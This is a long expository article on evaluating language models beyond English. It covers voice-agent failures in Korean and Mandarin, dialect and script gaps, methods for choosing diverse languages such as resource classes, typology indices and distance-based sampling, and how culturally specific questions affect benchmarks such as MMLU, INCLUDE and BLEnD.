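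Much of the trouble in Korean and Mandarin came at the start of the call, when the agent had to find the customer's record. The OpenAI and Google agents found it in 81–85% of English calls, 60–74% of Mandarin calls and 26–56% of Korean calls. Korean and Chinese callers gave their family name first, and the agents often searched as if the given name had come first. An English caller named Allison Reeves gives her given name first, so running more English calls would not reveal this mistake.

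In Korean, text agents completed 82.0% of the tasks, while the voice agents completed 40.9% of the same tasks. The text agents used different models, so the difference can't all be attributed to speech. Still, an evaluator can't assume from a maker's good results in written Korean that its product will also work by voice.

Developers' own documents contain little information about how much an English-only test misses. Caciolai and colleagues found that tests of leading agents outside English were mostly limited to knowledge questions with a single reply, such as those in Global MMLU. They cite as an example the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which is the testing report Anthropic published with the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking had no multilingual results. A good score on knowledge questions in Korean would not have shown that an agent couldn't find Korean customers.

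### Varieties of English

An English-only test can also miss large differences in how well a model handles different varieties of English. In 2022, Liang and colleagues tested how well models predict tweets. Meta's OPT-175B scored 1.506 bits per byte (lower is better) on tweets in White English and 2.114 on tweets in African American English.

A byte is the unit of computer storage that holds one English letter, space or punctuation mark. To calculate the score, researchers take the probability P that the model gives to the whole text and divide by the text's length in bytes:

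bits per byte = −log₂ P / number of bytes

A model that always gave the correct next character a probability of 100% would score 0, and one that always gave it 50% would score 1. OPT's scores correspond to a geometric mean probability of about 35% per character for tweets in White English and 23% for tweets in African American English. Its score was 40% higher, meaning worse, on the African American English tweets.

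This is good evidence that OPT handled African American English less well, but it doesn't show how many more mistakes the model would make when answering questions in that dialect. The two sets of tweets also had different content, so one set may have been harder to predict for reasons other than dialect. The comparison has the same weakness as the Tamil and Marathi scores in *MTVA-Bench*.

OPT is long out of date, and current models may not have the same gap. However, the newer multilingual benchmarks would mostly fail to detect one. BenchMAX has one English version of each item, and OmnilingualGAIA2 uses one English baseline, so neither would show a model's weakness in a particular dialect of English. Ray and colleagues included some variety within Hindi. One of their simulated callers speaks quickly and mixes in English, and another speaks patiently in Urdu-influenced Hindi, but the paper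 reports one Hindi score for both.

An evaluator who expects users to write or speak in African American, Nigerian or Indian English should therefore test those varieties directly. The easiest way is to have speakers rewrite existing test items in their own variety without changing the answers.

### What wider testing is for

The case for testing more languages rests on several separate reasons, and they don't all call for the same test.

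Fairness is one reason to measure how well a model works in each language. If a bank replaces its telephone staff with a voice agent, a Korean customer whose record the agent can't find gets worse service than an English-speaking customer. This can happen even if the same model is best in every language, because the best available model may still work less well in Korean than in English.

Testing in other languages can also find failures before users do, including some that can't occur in English. In Hindi, for example, verbs often reveal the speaker's gender. Ray and colleagues gave their agents female voices but inadvertently left the agent's gender out of the instructions. This omission would have had no visible effect in an English test, but the agents referred to themselves with masculine forms in 49.5% of Hindi calls.

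Other failures could occur in English but happen not to. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026) put the same political questions to models in several languages. When asked about threats to French elections, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned recent attacks on prospective candidates in English, Russian and German but left them out of all three of its French answers, so the people most likely to vote in the election got the least complete answer. In another comparison, Russian state or state-linked media appeared among the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 matching answers in English.

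Each of these findings rests on a few questions. Policy Genome also found no meaningful difference between languages for any of the seven models on two questions about US elections. Models don't always answer most accurately in English. In two of three rounds, Qwen3.7 Plus correctly confirmed in Russian that Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election, but denied it in English and Romanian.

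The last reason is that benchmarks affect what developers work on. Developers can use hundreds of English tests to see whether a change to a model helps in English, but without a Kazakh test, they may not notice that a change made the model's Kazakh worse. OpenAI and Qazaq Tili, an association for the Kazakh language, have built a set of Kazakh tests with the explicit goal of improving ChatGPT in the language. According to *ChatGPT's Kazakh Language Push Shows Why AI Must Go Beyond English* (Kemelova, 2026), the tests cover grammar, natural phrasing, proverbs and safety, among other things, and another 500 questions cover Kazakh history and culture.

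This shows that a developer will adopt a local benchmark as a target, but it doesn't yet show that the model has improved. The same project has also collected a corpus of 14 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for training models in Kazakh. Developers who use both the benchmark and the corpus need to keep the test questions out of the training text, or a rising score may only mean that the model has memorised the answers.

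### When English results are enough

There are two good arguments against this extra testing. The first is that strong models tend to be strong in every language. Plenty of evidence supports this, such as the high rank correlations in INCLUDE-2.0. In Ray and colleagues' tests, xAI's Grok completed the most tasks in all six languages, so a company that chose its agent on English task completion alone would also have made the right choice for Korea.

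I think this argument supports using English scores to reduce twenty candidates to three or four. It is weaker for choosing among those few, as the Japanese results for Cartesia's agent show. It also depends on the measure. When Ray and colleagues scored how natural and accurate the agents' speech was, a different configuration came first in Korean, in Mandarin and in the other three languages. The argument doesn't help decide whether the best model is good enough to use, because the best agent in a language can still fail most callers.

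The second argument is that software can translate a user's question into English, let the model answer in English, and translate the answer back. This is sensible for many written questions, particularly in languages that machines translate well. For example, very little can go wrong if somebody asks in German why the sky is blue.

But the English score then covers only the step between the two translations. Suppose the model answers 90% of English questions correctly, and each translation preserves what matters 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the answer, the user gets a good answer 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 81% of the time. If each translation succeeds only 80% of the time, that falls to 58%. The people who most need the workaround often speak the languages in which translation is worst. When Huang and colleagues had Qwen2.5 72B translate mathematics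 problems into other languages, its Swahili translations preserved only 71% of the accuracy that models achieved with human translations, while its German translations lost nothing. Gemma2 27B preserved 98% in Swahili, so the loss depends heavily on which model does the translating.

Some requests also lack information that English requires. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian often don't mark whether a noun is singular or plural, and Caciolai and colleagues found that agents working in these languages sometimes did more than the user had asked. If a Japanese user tells an agent to delete the email from her landlord, the request may not show whether she means one email or all of them. Translating it into English first wouldn't solve this, because the translator would have to choose between "email" and "emails", and the wrong choice could lead the agent to delete a year of correspondence.

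Names also cause failures. In Ray and colleagues' Mandarin calls, the agents had instructions to write all database queries in English, and some searches still failed after the caller had correctly spelled the name in Latin letters. Storing customers' names in Chinese characters raised one OpenAI agent's success rate from 36.7% to 53.3%, but the equivalent change in Hindi lowered it from 63.3% to 36.7%. These figures are rough because each test had only 30 tasks, but they suggest that a fix that works in one language needs testing in others.

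English results are therefore enough when the users will write in standard English, or when the evaluator only wants a shortlist. They may also be enough for a product that translates first, if somebody has tested the translation on the kinds of request that users will make. In other cases a small trial in the target language is a cheap way to find out. The evaluator takes items that the model has already answered in English, has native speakers translate them, and runs both versions. If q is the share of items that the model gets right in only one of the two languages, d is the difference in accuracy and n is the number of items, the standard error of the difference is:

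SE = √((q − d²) / n)

The strong models in BenchMAX mostly had the same result in both languages on more than 75% of items, so 25% is a cautious value for q in well-supported languages. With 200 items and a gap of 10 points, the standard error is about 3.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 to 17 points. That is enough to show a gap exists, but not to measure it precisely. Detecting a gap of 3 points would take more than 1,000 items.

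## Choosing which languages to test

The world has more than 7,000 languages, and even INCLUDE-2.0, one of the broadest benchmarks, covers only 91. The best choice of languages depends on what evaluators want to find out. A bank with customers in Kenya needs to test different languages from a researcher who wants to know whether a model can handle unfamiliar grammar.

| Rule for choosing | Question it helps to answer | Main weakness |
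|---|---|---|
| Number of speakers | How many people could the model serve well? | Leaves out nearly all small languages |
| Expected users | Will this product work for its customers? | Past usage undercounts people whom current models serve badly |
| Data resources | Does the model get worse as data gets scarcer? | The chosen languages may still be similar to each other |
| Language family | Does the model cope with languages of different descent? | Related languages can differ a lot, and unrelated ones can be alike |
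| Structural typology | Does the model cope with different kinds of grammar? | Needs good descriptions of each language and ignores culture |
| Script | Can the model read and write these letters? | Very different languages share the Latin alphabet |
| Region | Does the model work for languages from every part of the world? | Neighbouring languages can be very different |
| Availability | What can we test this month? | Favours languages that models already handle well |

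Most selections combine several rules. For *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a group of government AI safety institutes chose nine languages, including French, Telugu and Swahili, because they ranged from high-resource to low-resource and native speakers were available. *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* (2026) started with languages that each make up less than 0.05% of C4, a huge collection of web text, and then aimed for a variety of families, scripts and regions. Its published list of 19 languages still includes nine from South Asia and only one, Amharic, from Africa.

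### The six resource classes

The usual scale for how much data a language has comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes. For each language, the paper counted the labelled datasets (collections in which people have marked the right answers) in two research catalogues, and used the number of Wikipedia pages as a measure of how much unlabelled text there is.

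| Class | Languages | Speakers | Data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Almost none | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | 222 | 1.0 billion | Some text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Fijian, Navajo |
| 2 | 19 | 0.3 billion | A few labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao, Irish |
| 3 | 28 | 1.1 billion | Plenty of text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Plenty of text, a fair amount of labelled data | Russian, Korean |
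| 5 | 7 | 2.5 billion | Plenty of both | English, Spanish, Japanese |

Languages in class 0 have fewer than half a million speakers on average, so a list of the most widely spoken languages would include few, if any. Joshi and colleagues found one official language with 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, and another with 18 million speakers and only 5,500 articles.

Testing only the better-resourced languages also narrows the range of grammar. The World Atlas of Language Structures, a database of grammatical and other features, sorts languages into 1,139 categories, such as the possible orders of subject, verb and object. Joshi and colleagues found that 549 of these occur in classes 0 to 2 but in none of the languages in classes 3 to 5. Many of the 549 are rare, however, and the most neglected feature, which concerns double negatives, applies to only 38 languages.

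The classes are still in use. In *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), Ranathunga and de Silva sorted the languages again with newer data. *Shoulders of Giants* (2024) used their version and found that at least three quarters of the class 0 languages had no resources on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes a checklist suggesting that researchers use the scale to report how well-resourced their languages are. The scale describes public data, though, so a company may have trained its model on much more text in a language than the class indicates.

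### Measuring diversity

In *XCOPA*, Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues (2020) proposed three measures of how varied a set of languages is and applied them to their own benchmark, which tests everyday cause and effect in 11 languages. In a typical item, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the model has to choose whether she then pours milk in the bowl or loses her appetite.

Their typology index uses entropy, which measures how evenly the languages divide between the possible values of a feature:

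H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of languages with each value. For a yes-or-no feature, such as whether the verb comes before its object, if ten languages are split five to five, H is −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit, the maximum. If the split is nine to one, H is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.47 bits. If all ten are the same, H is 0. The index is the average of H over 103 such features.

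The family index is the number of language families divided by the number of languages. The geography index is the entropy of the languages' spread over six large regions. Seven of XCOPA's languages are from Eurasia, and there is one each from Africa, North America, South America and Papunesia (the islands from Indonesia to the Pacific), which gives:

H = 7/11 × log₂(11/7) + 4 × 1/11 × log₂ 11 = 1.67 bits

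An even spread over all six regions would give 2.58 bits. Ponti and colleagues report the maximum as ln 6, or about 1.79, which uses the natural logarithm rather than base 2. Comparing XCOPA's 1.67 bits with 1.79 would make XCOPA look more evenly spread than it is.

| Benchmark | Task | Typology | Family | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | Cause and effect | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| TyDiQA | Answering questions | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
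| XNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| PAWS-X | Recognising paraphrases | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0 |

XCOPA has twice the family score of XNLI but almost the same typology score, so choosing each language from a different family seems to have added little grammatical variety. Even a benchmark with a single language gets a perfect 1 on the family index, and adding Portuguese to a list that already has Spanish lowers the score, although the longer list tests everything the shorter one did.

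### Choosing languages by distance

Many researchers call their languages "typologically diverse" without measuring how diverse they are. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (Ploeger, Poelman et al., 2024) found 110 papers that made this claim. The median paper used 11 languages. One paper used only English, French and Spanish, and four didn't name their languages. English appeared in 63 papers and German in 60, while no language from the Americas appeared in more than ten.

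A skewed selection of languages can raise a model's average score. XLM-R, an older multilingual model, averaged 79.2% over the 15 languages of XNLI, 12 of which build word forms mainly with suffixes. The average fell to 76.5% when Ploeger and colleagues gave each type of word-building equal weight. But Swahili was the only language in the prefixing group, so the drop may be due more to the small amount of Swahili in XLM-R's training data than to prefixes.

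Picking languages from different families is a common remedy, but it works less well than one might expect. Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*, compared the languages in Grambank, a database of grammatical features. For 32% of them, the most similar language belonged to another family. The researchers therefore choose languages directly by grammatical distance:

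1. Decide which languages are in the pool, and drop any for which more than 25% of the features are missing.
2. Write each language as a row of 0s and 1s, one for each of 209 yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a word for "the" or "a".
3. Calculate the distance between every pair of languages.
4. Start with the language that has the largest total distance from all the others, and add the one farthest from it.
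5. Add further languages by one of two rules, MaxSum or MaxMin, until the sample is large enough.

The distance between two languages is:

distance = √((d / s) × number of features on which they differ)

Here d is the number of features and s is the number with a known value in both languages. If there are five features, four are known for both languages, and two of those four differ, the distance is √(5/4 × 2) ≈ 1.58. Without the factor d/s, a language could look similar to the others merely because linguists had described fewer of its features.

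Suppose an evaluator wants three of four imaginary languages, with these distances on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| B | | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| C | | | 0.40 |

A comes first because it has the largest total distance, 2.25, and B comes second because it is farthest from A. MaxSum then adds the language with the largest total distance from A and B. That total is 1.05 for C (0.85 + 0.20) and 0.95 for D (0.50 + 0.45), so MaxSum picks C, even though C is very similar to B. MaxMin adds the language that is farthest from its nearest neighbor in the sample. That distance is 0.20 for C and 0.45 for D, so MaxMin picks D. This makes MaxMin better for avoiding near-duplicates, though MaxSum is better for finding extreme cases.

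Ploeger and colleagues tested both rules on a task with 1,506 languages, in which a model sorts Bible verses into six topics. They compared the scores of XLM-R Large on various samples of 20 languages with its average over the whole set:

| Languages | Average score |
|---|---|
| The 20 that researchers use most | 59.7% |
| 20 by MaxMin | 13.6% |
| 20 by MaxSum | 5.9% |
| 20 at random from different families | 8.6% |
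| 20 at random from different genera (branches of families) | 10.3% |
| All 1,506 | 10.1% |

The model's average score on the popular languages was about six times its average across all languages. This is strong evidence against using popular languages to estimate performance across the world's languages, but weaker evidence for MaxSum and MaxMin. Random draws from different genera came closest to the full average, though a single draw typically differed from the mean of such draws by about 3 points. MaxSum and MaxMin deliberately favour unusual languages, so there is no particular reason for their averages to match the full average.

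The gap between 59.7% and 10.1% probably also has little to do with grammar. Guessing among six topics would yield about 17%, so XLM-R evidently couldn't process most of these languages at all. It was trained on only 100 languages, which probably included the popular 20.

Choosing by distance alone can also select a language that hardly anybody could test. When Ploeger and colleagues looked for the best addition to FLORES-200, a large translation benchmark, MaxSum picked Tariana, from a remote part of north-west Brazil. They suggest restricting the pool of candidate languages first. For a collection of grammatically annotated texts, they limited the pool to 17 languages for which people had offered to provide data, and MaxSum picked Seri, a language with no known relatives.

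### Four tasks in 198 languages

In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) checked whether the usual languages are representative on more ordinary tests. They used XNLI, PAWS-X, XCOPA and XStoryCloze, in which a model picks the right ending for a short story. Each benchmark has human translations in 7 to 15 languages. The researchers used Meta's translation model NLLB to translate the English items into 198 languages, and then tested XLM-R, BLOOMz and Aya-101.

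First they compared the machine translations with the human ones, where both existed. Accuracy differed by about 2.6 points on average. They also ranked the languages by each model's accuracy, once with human and once with machine translations. The rank correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 and averaged 0.87. Machine translation therefore seems good enough to show roughly which languages a model finds difficult. This check doesn't show whether machine translation would rank different models correctly.

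Machine translation can also go badly wrong in a single language. On XCOPA, XLM-R scored 49% with the human Quechua translation and 59% with the machine translation. In Burmese, Aya's accuracy on the story endings fell from 94% to 86%.

Rajaee and colleagues call a language low-resource for a model if it makes up more than 0% but less than 0.1% of the model's training data. They compare the low-resource languages in each original benchmark with all the low-resource languages in their expanded version. They exclude PAWS-X from this comparison because its original version has no low-resource languages.

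| Task | XLM-R: original / expanded | BLOOMz: original / expanded | Aya: original / expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 66.4% / 61.7% | 63.0% / 54.3% | 82.8% / 79.8% |
| XStoryCloze | 74.1% / 69.9% | 79.4% / 64.5% | 85.5% / 86.4% |
| XNLI | 74.4% / 71.9% | 70.9% / 68.3% | 73.5% / 75.5% |

XLM-R and BLOOMz did worse on the expanded set of languages in every task. On XCOPA, where each item has two options, BLOOMz scored only 4.3 points above chance in the expanded set, compared with 13 points in the original selection. The choice of languages made much less difference among high-resource languages, where XLM-R's accuracy on XNLI was 82.2% in the original selection and 81.5% in the expanded set.

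The size of the low-resource gap is uncertain. BLOOMz's low-resource averages for the original languages match its Swahili scores, so Swahili was apparently the only low-resource language in each original benchmark, and the quality of its translation could change the result a lot. XLM-R's accuracy on XCOPA in Swahili was 66% with the human translation and 58% with the machine translation, and this 8-point difference is larger than the 4.7 points in the table. NLLB also translates less well into low-resource languages, so translation errors may explain some of the drop.

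Aya, the newest of the three models, reversed the pattern on two of the three tasks. All three models are old by now, and current models may have smaller gaps or none. The results are still a good reason not to let one or two languages represent all low-resource languages.

### Dialects and scripts

After choosing a language, an evaluator still has to choose which variety of it to test. Modern Standard Arabic is the language of news and formal writing, but people mostly speak regional dialects. *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, criticises the established Arabic test suites, including HELM Arabic, for not covering dialect at all.

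For *DialectalArabicMMLU*, Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025) had people translate 3,135 questions from a corrected version of MMLU into Standard Arabic and five dialects. Nineteen small open models averaged 62.8% in English, 51.9% in Standard Arabic and 47.7% in the dialects. Moroccan was the hardest dialect, at 45.0%, and shared the fewest words with Standard Arabic. A much larger model, Jais-2-70B, still had a gap, scoring 70.7% in Standard Arabic and 67.2% in the dialects.

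The strongest models may no longer do worse in dialect than in Standard Arabic when they only have to choose an answer. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri et al., 2026) tested models on conversations about daily life in 13 countries. GPT-5 picked the culturally appropriate reply 94.3% of the time in Standard Arabic and 94.8% in dialect. But when it had to write replies in a particular country's dialect, language identification software recognised that dialect in only 45% of them. The software makes mistakes, and it recognised Standard Arabic in only 72% of the replies meant to be in Standard Arabic. Even so, a multiple-choice test could not have revealed this problem. If a product will write to customers in dialect, the evaluator should also test how well the model writes in that dialect.

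Scripts need a similar check. Serbian speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters. People write Punjabi in one script in India and another in Pakistan, and many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters on their phones. Rajaee and colleagues excluded languages whose script a model had never seen, which left out some of the cases where a model is most likely to fail.

The test is easy to run for Serbian because software can convert Cyrillic to Latin letters almost mechanically. The words stay the same, so a difference in accuracy must come from the script. Arabic dialects are harder to test because they have no standard spelling. This is probably one reason Al Kautsar and colleagues counted 40% more distinct words in their dialect conversations than in the Standard Arabic versions, although the dialect text was slightly shorter. An evaluator can include several common spellings of the same item.

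### Many languages or many questions

With a fixed budget, a benchmark can cover more languages or include more questions in each. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tests grammar in 101 languages, while *Mizan* focuses on the Arabic of one country.

Suppose an evaluator can afford 2,000 items and the model gets about 70% right. Suppose also that the languages are a random draw, and that the model's true accuracy varies between languages with a standard deviation σ of 15 points. With L languages and n items in each, the standard errors are:

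one language: √(p(1 − p) / n)

average over languages: √(σ² / L + p(1 − p) / (L × n))

| Plan | 95% margin for one language | 95% margin for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 languages, 20 items each | ±20 points | ±4 points |
| 10 languages, 200 items each | ±6 points | ±10 points |

Testing more languages gives a better estimate of the overall average but makes the result for each language almost useless. Even if the model were equally good in all 100 languages, there would be an 82% chance that at least one scored 45% or lower by bad luck. An evaluator who reported that language as a weakness would be wrong.

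In *Beyond Scores and Rankings*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in practice. They cut eight multilingual benchmarks to a random 10% of their items. The models stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but the short tests identified only 41% of each model's three weakest abilities. Sampling separately from each ability raised this to 57%. These abilities combine items from all languages, so the figures don't directly show how often a short test would miss a model's weakest language. That risk is probably similar, because it also comes from having few items per group.

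A sensible compromise is to test many languages briefly, then run a longer test on the languages with the lowest scores and on those that matter most to users. The longer test needs new items, because a language may have scored low partly by chance on the first set, and reusing those items would count the same chance result again.

### Ten languages for two purposes

A company that plans to offer a support assistant worldwide but has no customer records yet might reasonably choose the languages by number of speakers: English, Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish, Arabic, French, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian and Indonesian. This list scores poorly on Ponti and colleagues' indices. Seven of the ten languages are Indo-European, which gives a family index of 0.4, and nine count as Eurasian, which gives a geography index of 0.47 bits. All ten are in resource class 3 or higher.

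None of this is a serious problem for the company, since it wants to serve many people rather than sample the range of the world's grammars. It would gain more from adding regional varieties, such as Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic or Nigerian and Indian English, than from replacing Portuguese with Georgian. With about 200 test items per language, it could then decide for each language whether the assistant is good enough to launch.

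A researcher who wants to find weaknesses that these languages would miss needs a different list. NLLB supports all ten of the following, so native speakers could start by correcting a machine translation:

| Language | Family | Region | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Niger-Congo | Africa | Many grammatical prefixes |
| Amharic | Afro-Asiatic | Africa | Vowel changes inside words, Ethiopic script |
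| Tamil | Dravidian | Eurasia | Long chains of suffixes |
| Georgian | Kartvelian | Eurasia | Verbs that mark both subject and object |
| Korean | Koreanic | Eurasia | Verb endings that depend on politeness |
| Burmese | Sino-Tibetan | Eurasia | A script without regular spaces between words |
| Fijian | Austronesian | Papunesia | Verbs at the start of the sentence |
| Haitian Creole | Creole | North America | Very few word endings |
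| Quechua | Quechuan | South America | Suffixes for how the speaker knows something |
| Guarani | Tupian | South America | Verb prefixes for person |

The family index is now 1 and the geography index is 2.12 bits. The number of scripts is still six, because half of each list uses the Latin alphabet. Since family and region are only rough guides to grammar, the researcher should calculate the Grambank distances before paying any translators, and replace any language that is very similar to another.

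The researcher chose the languages on this list for being unusual, so the model's average score on them would not estimate how well it does across the world's languages. That estimate would require a random sample, probably of many more than ten languages.

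## Choosing cultural content

After choosing the languages, benchmark designers still have to decide what the questions should be about. A Spanish test could cover photosynthesis, Mexican school customs or American contract law, and a company in Mexico would learn something different about a model from each. Researchers also use the word "cultural" for at least four abilities, which need different questions and scoring methods.

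### Facts, norms, values and tasks

Knowledge of local facts is the easiest of these to test, because a well-written question has one right answer that anyone can check in a local source. An example could be "What is the Chinese name for the travel rush around the Spring Festival?" (*Chunyun*).

Norms are what a group expects of its members. Each question in Moral Scenarios, one of the subjects in MMLU, describes two actions and asks which of them are clearly wrong by ordinary moral standards in the US. Such a question has a right answer only for a particular group at a particular time, and only if most of the group agrees.

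Questions about values have no right answer. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) gave several models the Values Survey Module, a questionnaire by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, and had them answer as people from 20 countries. One question is how important it is for an ideal job to leave enough time for home life. Researchers can compare a model's answers with those of real respondents, but a close match only shows that the model can imitate an average respondent. Its career advice may still not reflect those values.

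The last ability is acting suitably in a local task. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu et al., 2026) gives the example of choosing flowers for a Chinese festival in late August. The model has to identify the festival, recall its customs and the meanings of different flowers, and then make a recommendation. Tasks like this often have several good answers. To make scoring easier, *CulturALL* requires a short, objective answer and uses multiple choice where that isn't practical.

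Even then, the answer can go out of date, because traditional Chinese festivals follow the lunar calendar. Qixi, a festival for lovers, fell on August 29 in 2025. In 2026, the festival in the last week of August was the Ghost Festival, when families honour the dead and a bouquet chosen for Qixi would hardly be suitable.

An evaluator should choose cultural content based on how people will use the model. A benefits helpline depends mostly on facts, while a model that helps people write condolence letters needs both knowledge of the norms and the ability to apply them.

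### How American MMLU is

To measure how much cultural knowledge MMLU requires, Singh and colleagues drew 50 questions from each of its 57 subjects, 2,850 in total, and had 200 annotators review them in English. For each question, at least three annotators marked whether the answer depended on knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. A mark counted if at least half of them agreed. Questions with at least one mark that counted are classed as culturally sensitive, and the rest as culturally agnostic.

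The annotators marked 792 questions, or 28%, as sensitive. Of the culture tags, 86.5% were Western, 4% were South Asian and 1.1% were African. About 74% of the questions on Western culture were about the United States. Among the questions that needed geographic knowledge, 64.5% were about North America and 20.4% were about Europe. A Swahili translation of MMLU therefore has many more questions about the US than about any country where people speak Swahili.

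The 28% includes questions about every culture and region, although Singh and colleagues at one point describe it as the share that needs knowledge of Western cultures. It is also an average across subjects rather than the share of all MMLU questions, because they sampled 50 questions from each subject regardless of its size. For example, every sampled question in Moral Scenarios was sensitive, but that subject's 895 questions make up about 6% of MMLU and its 50 sampled questions less than 2% of the sample. The share for the whole benchmark could well be higher than 28%.

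### Whether cultural questions change the ranking

Singh and colleagues then tested 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to see whether cultural questions affect which model ranks highest. In each language, they ranked the models on all 2,850 questions, then on the sensitive questions and the agnostic questions separately.

| | Sensitive questions | Agnostic questions |
|---|---|---|
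| Number of questions | 792 | 2,058 |
| Share from the humanities | 56% | 10% |
| Share from science, technology and mathematics | 3% | 45% |
| Changes in rank, average per language | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Total places moved, average per language | 7.3 | 3.7 |

They conclude that rankings are more volatile on culturally sensitive questions. But much of this difference would arise whatever the questions were about, because the agnostic questions make up 72% of the set that both groups are compared with. If S is a model's accuracy on the sensitive questions and A its accuracy on the agnostic ones, then:

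overall = 0.28 S + 0.72 A

S − overall = 0.72 (S − A)

A − overall = 0.28 (A − S)

Suppose a model scores 70% on the sensitive questions and 60% on the agnostic ones. Its overall accuracy is 62.8%, which is 7.2 points from the sensitive score but only 2.8 points from the agnostic one. The first distance is about 2.6 times the second for every model. If Singh and colleagues had split the questions at random into groups of 792 and 2,058, the smaller group would probably still have changed the ranking more.

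The mix of subjects probably matters too. Qwen2.5 7B fell three places on the sensitive questions in French, German and Spanish. This could be because it knows little about Western culture, or because it is better at science than at the humanities. When Romanou and colleagues tested small models on the exams in INCLUDE, the Qwen models led in science and technology, while Google's Gemma-7B led in the humanities.

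Group size can't explain everything, since the two groups had the same sizes in every language. High-resource languages averaged 6.8 changes in rank on the sensitive questions and 3.3 on the agnostic ones, while low-resource languages averaged 3.7 and 3.3. One possible reason is that the models' scores are further apart in low-resource languages, so the models rarely swap places.

Singh and colleagues also made a smaller set, Global MMLU Lite, with 200 culturally sensitive and 200 culturally agnostic questions. They report that model rankings still moved more on the sensitive half. In Hindi, however, a model called SEA-LION v3 rose three places on the agnostic half and didn't move on the sensitive half. The two halves may also cover different subjects, so a fairer test would compare sensitive and agnostic questions within the same field. The annotated set has enough questions for this, with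 at least 208 of each kind in both the humanities and the social sciences.

The labels are good evidence of what MMLU covers, but the ranking test is weak evidence that cultural knowledge changes which model is best. Singh and colleagues' advice to report the two scores separately is still sensible, because a buyer in Kenya may not care whether a model knows American history.

The same paper also compares human and machine translations of the sensitive questions in three languages. In French, models generally did better on the human translations, and in Korean the results were mixed. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on the machine translations. This may be because much of the Yoruba text they learned from was machine-translated, or because machine translations stay closer to the English wording. Either way, a machine-translated test could overstate how well a model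 works for Yoruba speakers. Yoruba is only one low-resource language, so the pattern may not hold for others.

### Exams and everyday life

INCLUDE allows a cleaner comparison of local and general questions than MMLU, because it has both kinds in the same subject. Romanou and colleagues collected its 197,243 questions from exams in 52 countries. Native speakers checked about 60% of them against the original documents, and the rest came from earlier benchmarks. The researchers labelled 34.4% of the questions as independent of region, 18.8% as about local rules, 16.4% as cultural and 30.4% as possibly depending on the region in less obvious ways. They labelled whole exams, so a general question in a law exam counts as local.

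GPT-4o scored 79.0% on a sample of 22,635 of the questions. In Greek, it averaged 71.3% overall but only 54.1% on medical licensing questions. However, a low score in a local subject doesn't prove that a lack of local knowledge caused it, since GPT-4o's averages were lowest in subjects such as mathematics and chemistry.

History was one of the few subjects in which the researchers could separate the two. Some exams covered the history of one country or region, and others world history as taught there. Across 11,148 questions, GPT-4o did better on world history than on national or regional history in every language with both kinds of exam, except Telugu. This is fairly good evidence of a gap in local knowledge, though an exam on Armenian history may also go into more detail than one on world history.

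Exams contain little about what people eat or how they spend their holidays. For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) therefore asked people in 16 countries and regions to write questions about daily life. They removed questions that made sense in only one place, leaving 500 they could ask everywhere, such as what snack preschool children commonly eat. Usually five people from each place answered each question, and a model's short answer counts as right if any of them gave it. In the multiple-choice version, the right option is the most common local answer, and the wrong options are mostly answers from other countries.

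The models averaged 79.2% on short questions about the US in English and 12.2% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. GPT-4 scored 31.6 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, although both sets of questions were in Korean. It often answered questions about North Korea as if they were about South Korea. It repeatedly named *seblak*, a famous local dish, in answer to different questions about food in West Java, and it invented an Azerbaijani basketball star.

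Scores have risen a lot since then. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition based on BLEnD, the best system got 98.5% of the multiple-choice questions right. GPT-4.1, the organisers' baseline, scored 95.2% on questions about the US and 79.9% on those about Azerbaijan. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), by one of the competing teams, explains that the competition provided no BLEnD training data, in order to test general ability rather than memory. But Myung and colleagues had put the data online in 2024, so models could have learned the answers anyway.

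The multiple-choice format also allows shortcuts. A model that has learned to associate kimchi with Korea can rule it out in a question about Greek food without having learned what Greeks eat. To make such shortcuts harder, *The GaoYao Benchmark* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds more plausible wrong options and uses a language model to reword the questions.

| Model | Original BLEnD questions | Harder versions |
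|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 78.1% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5-chat | 78.5% | 70.4% |

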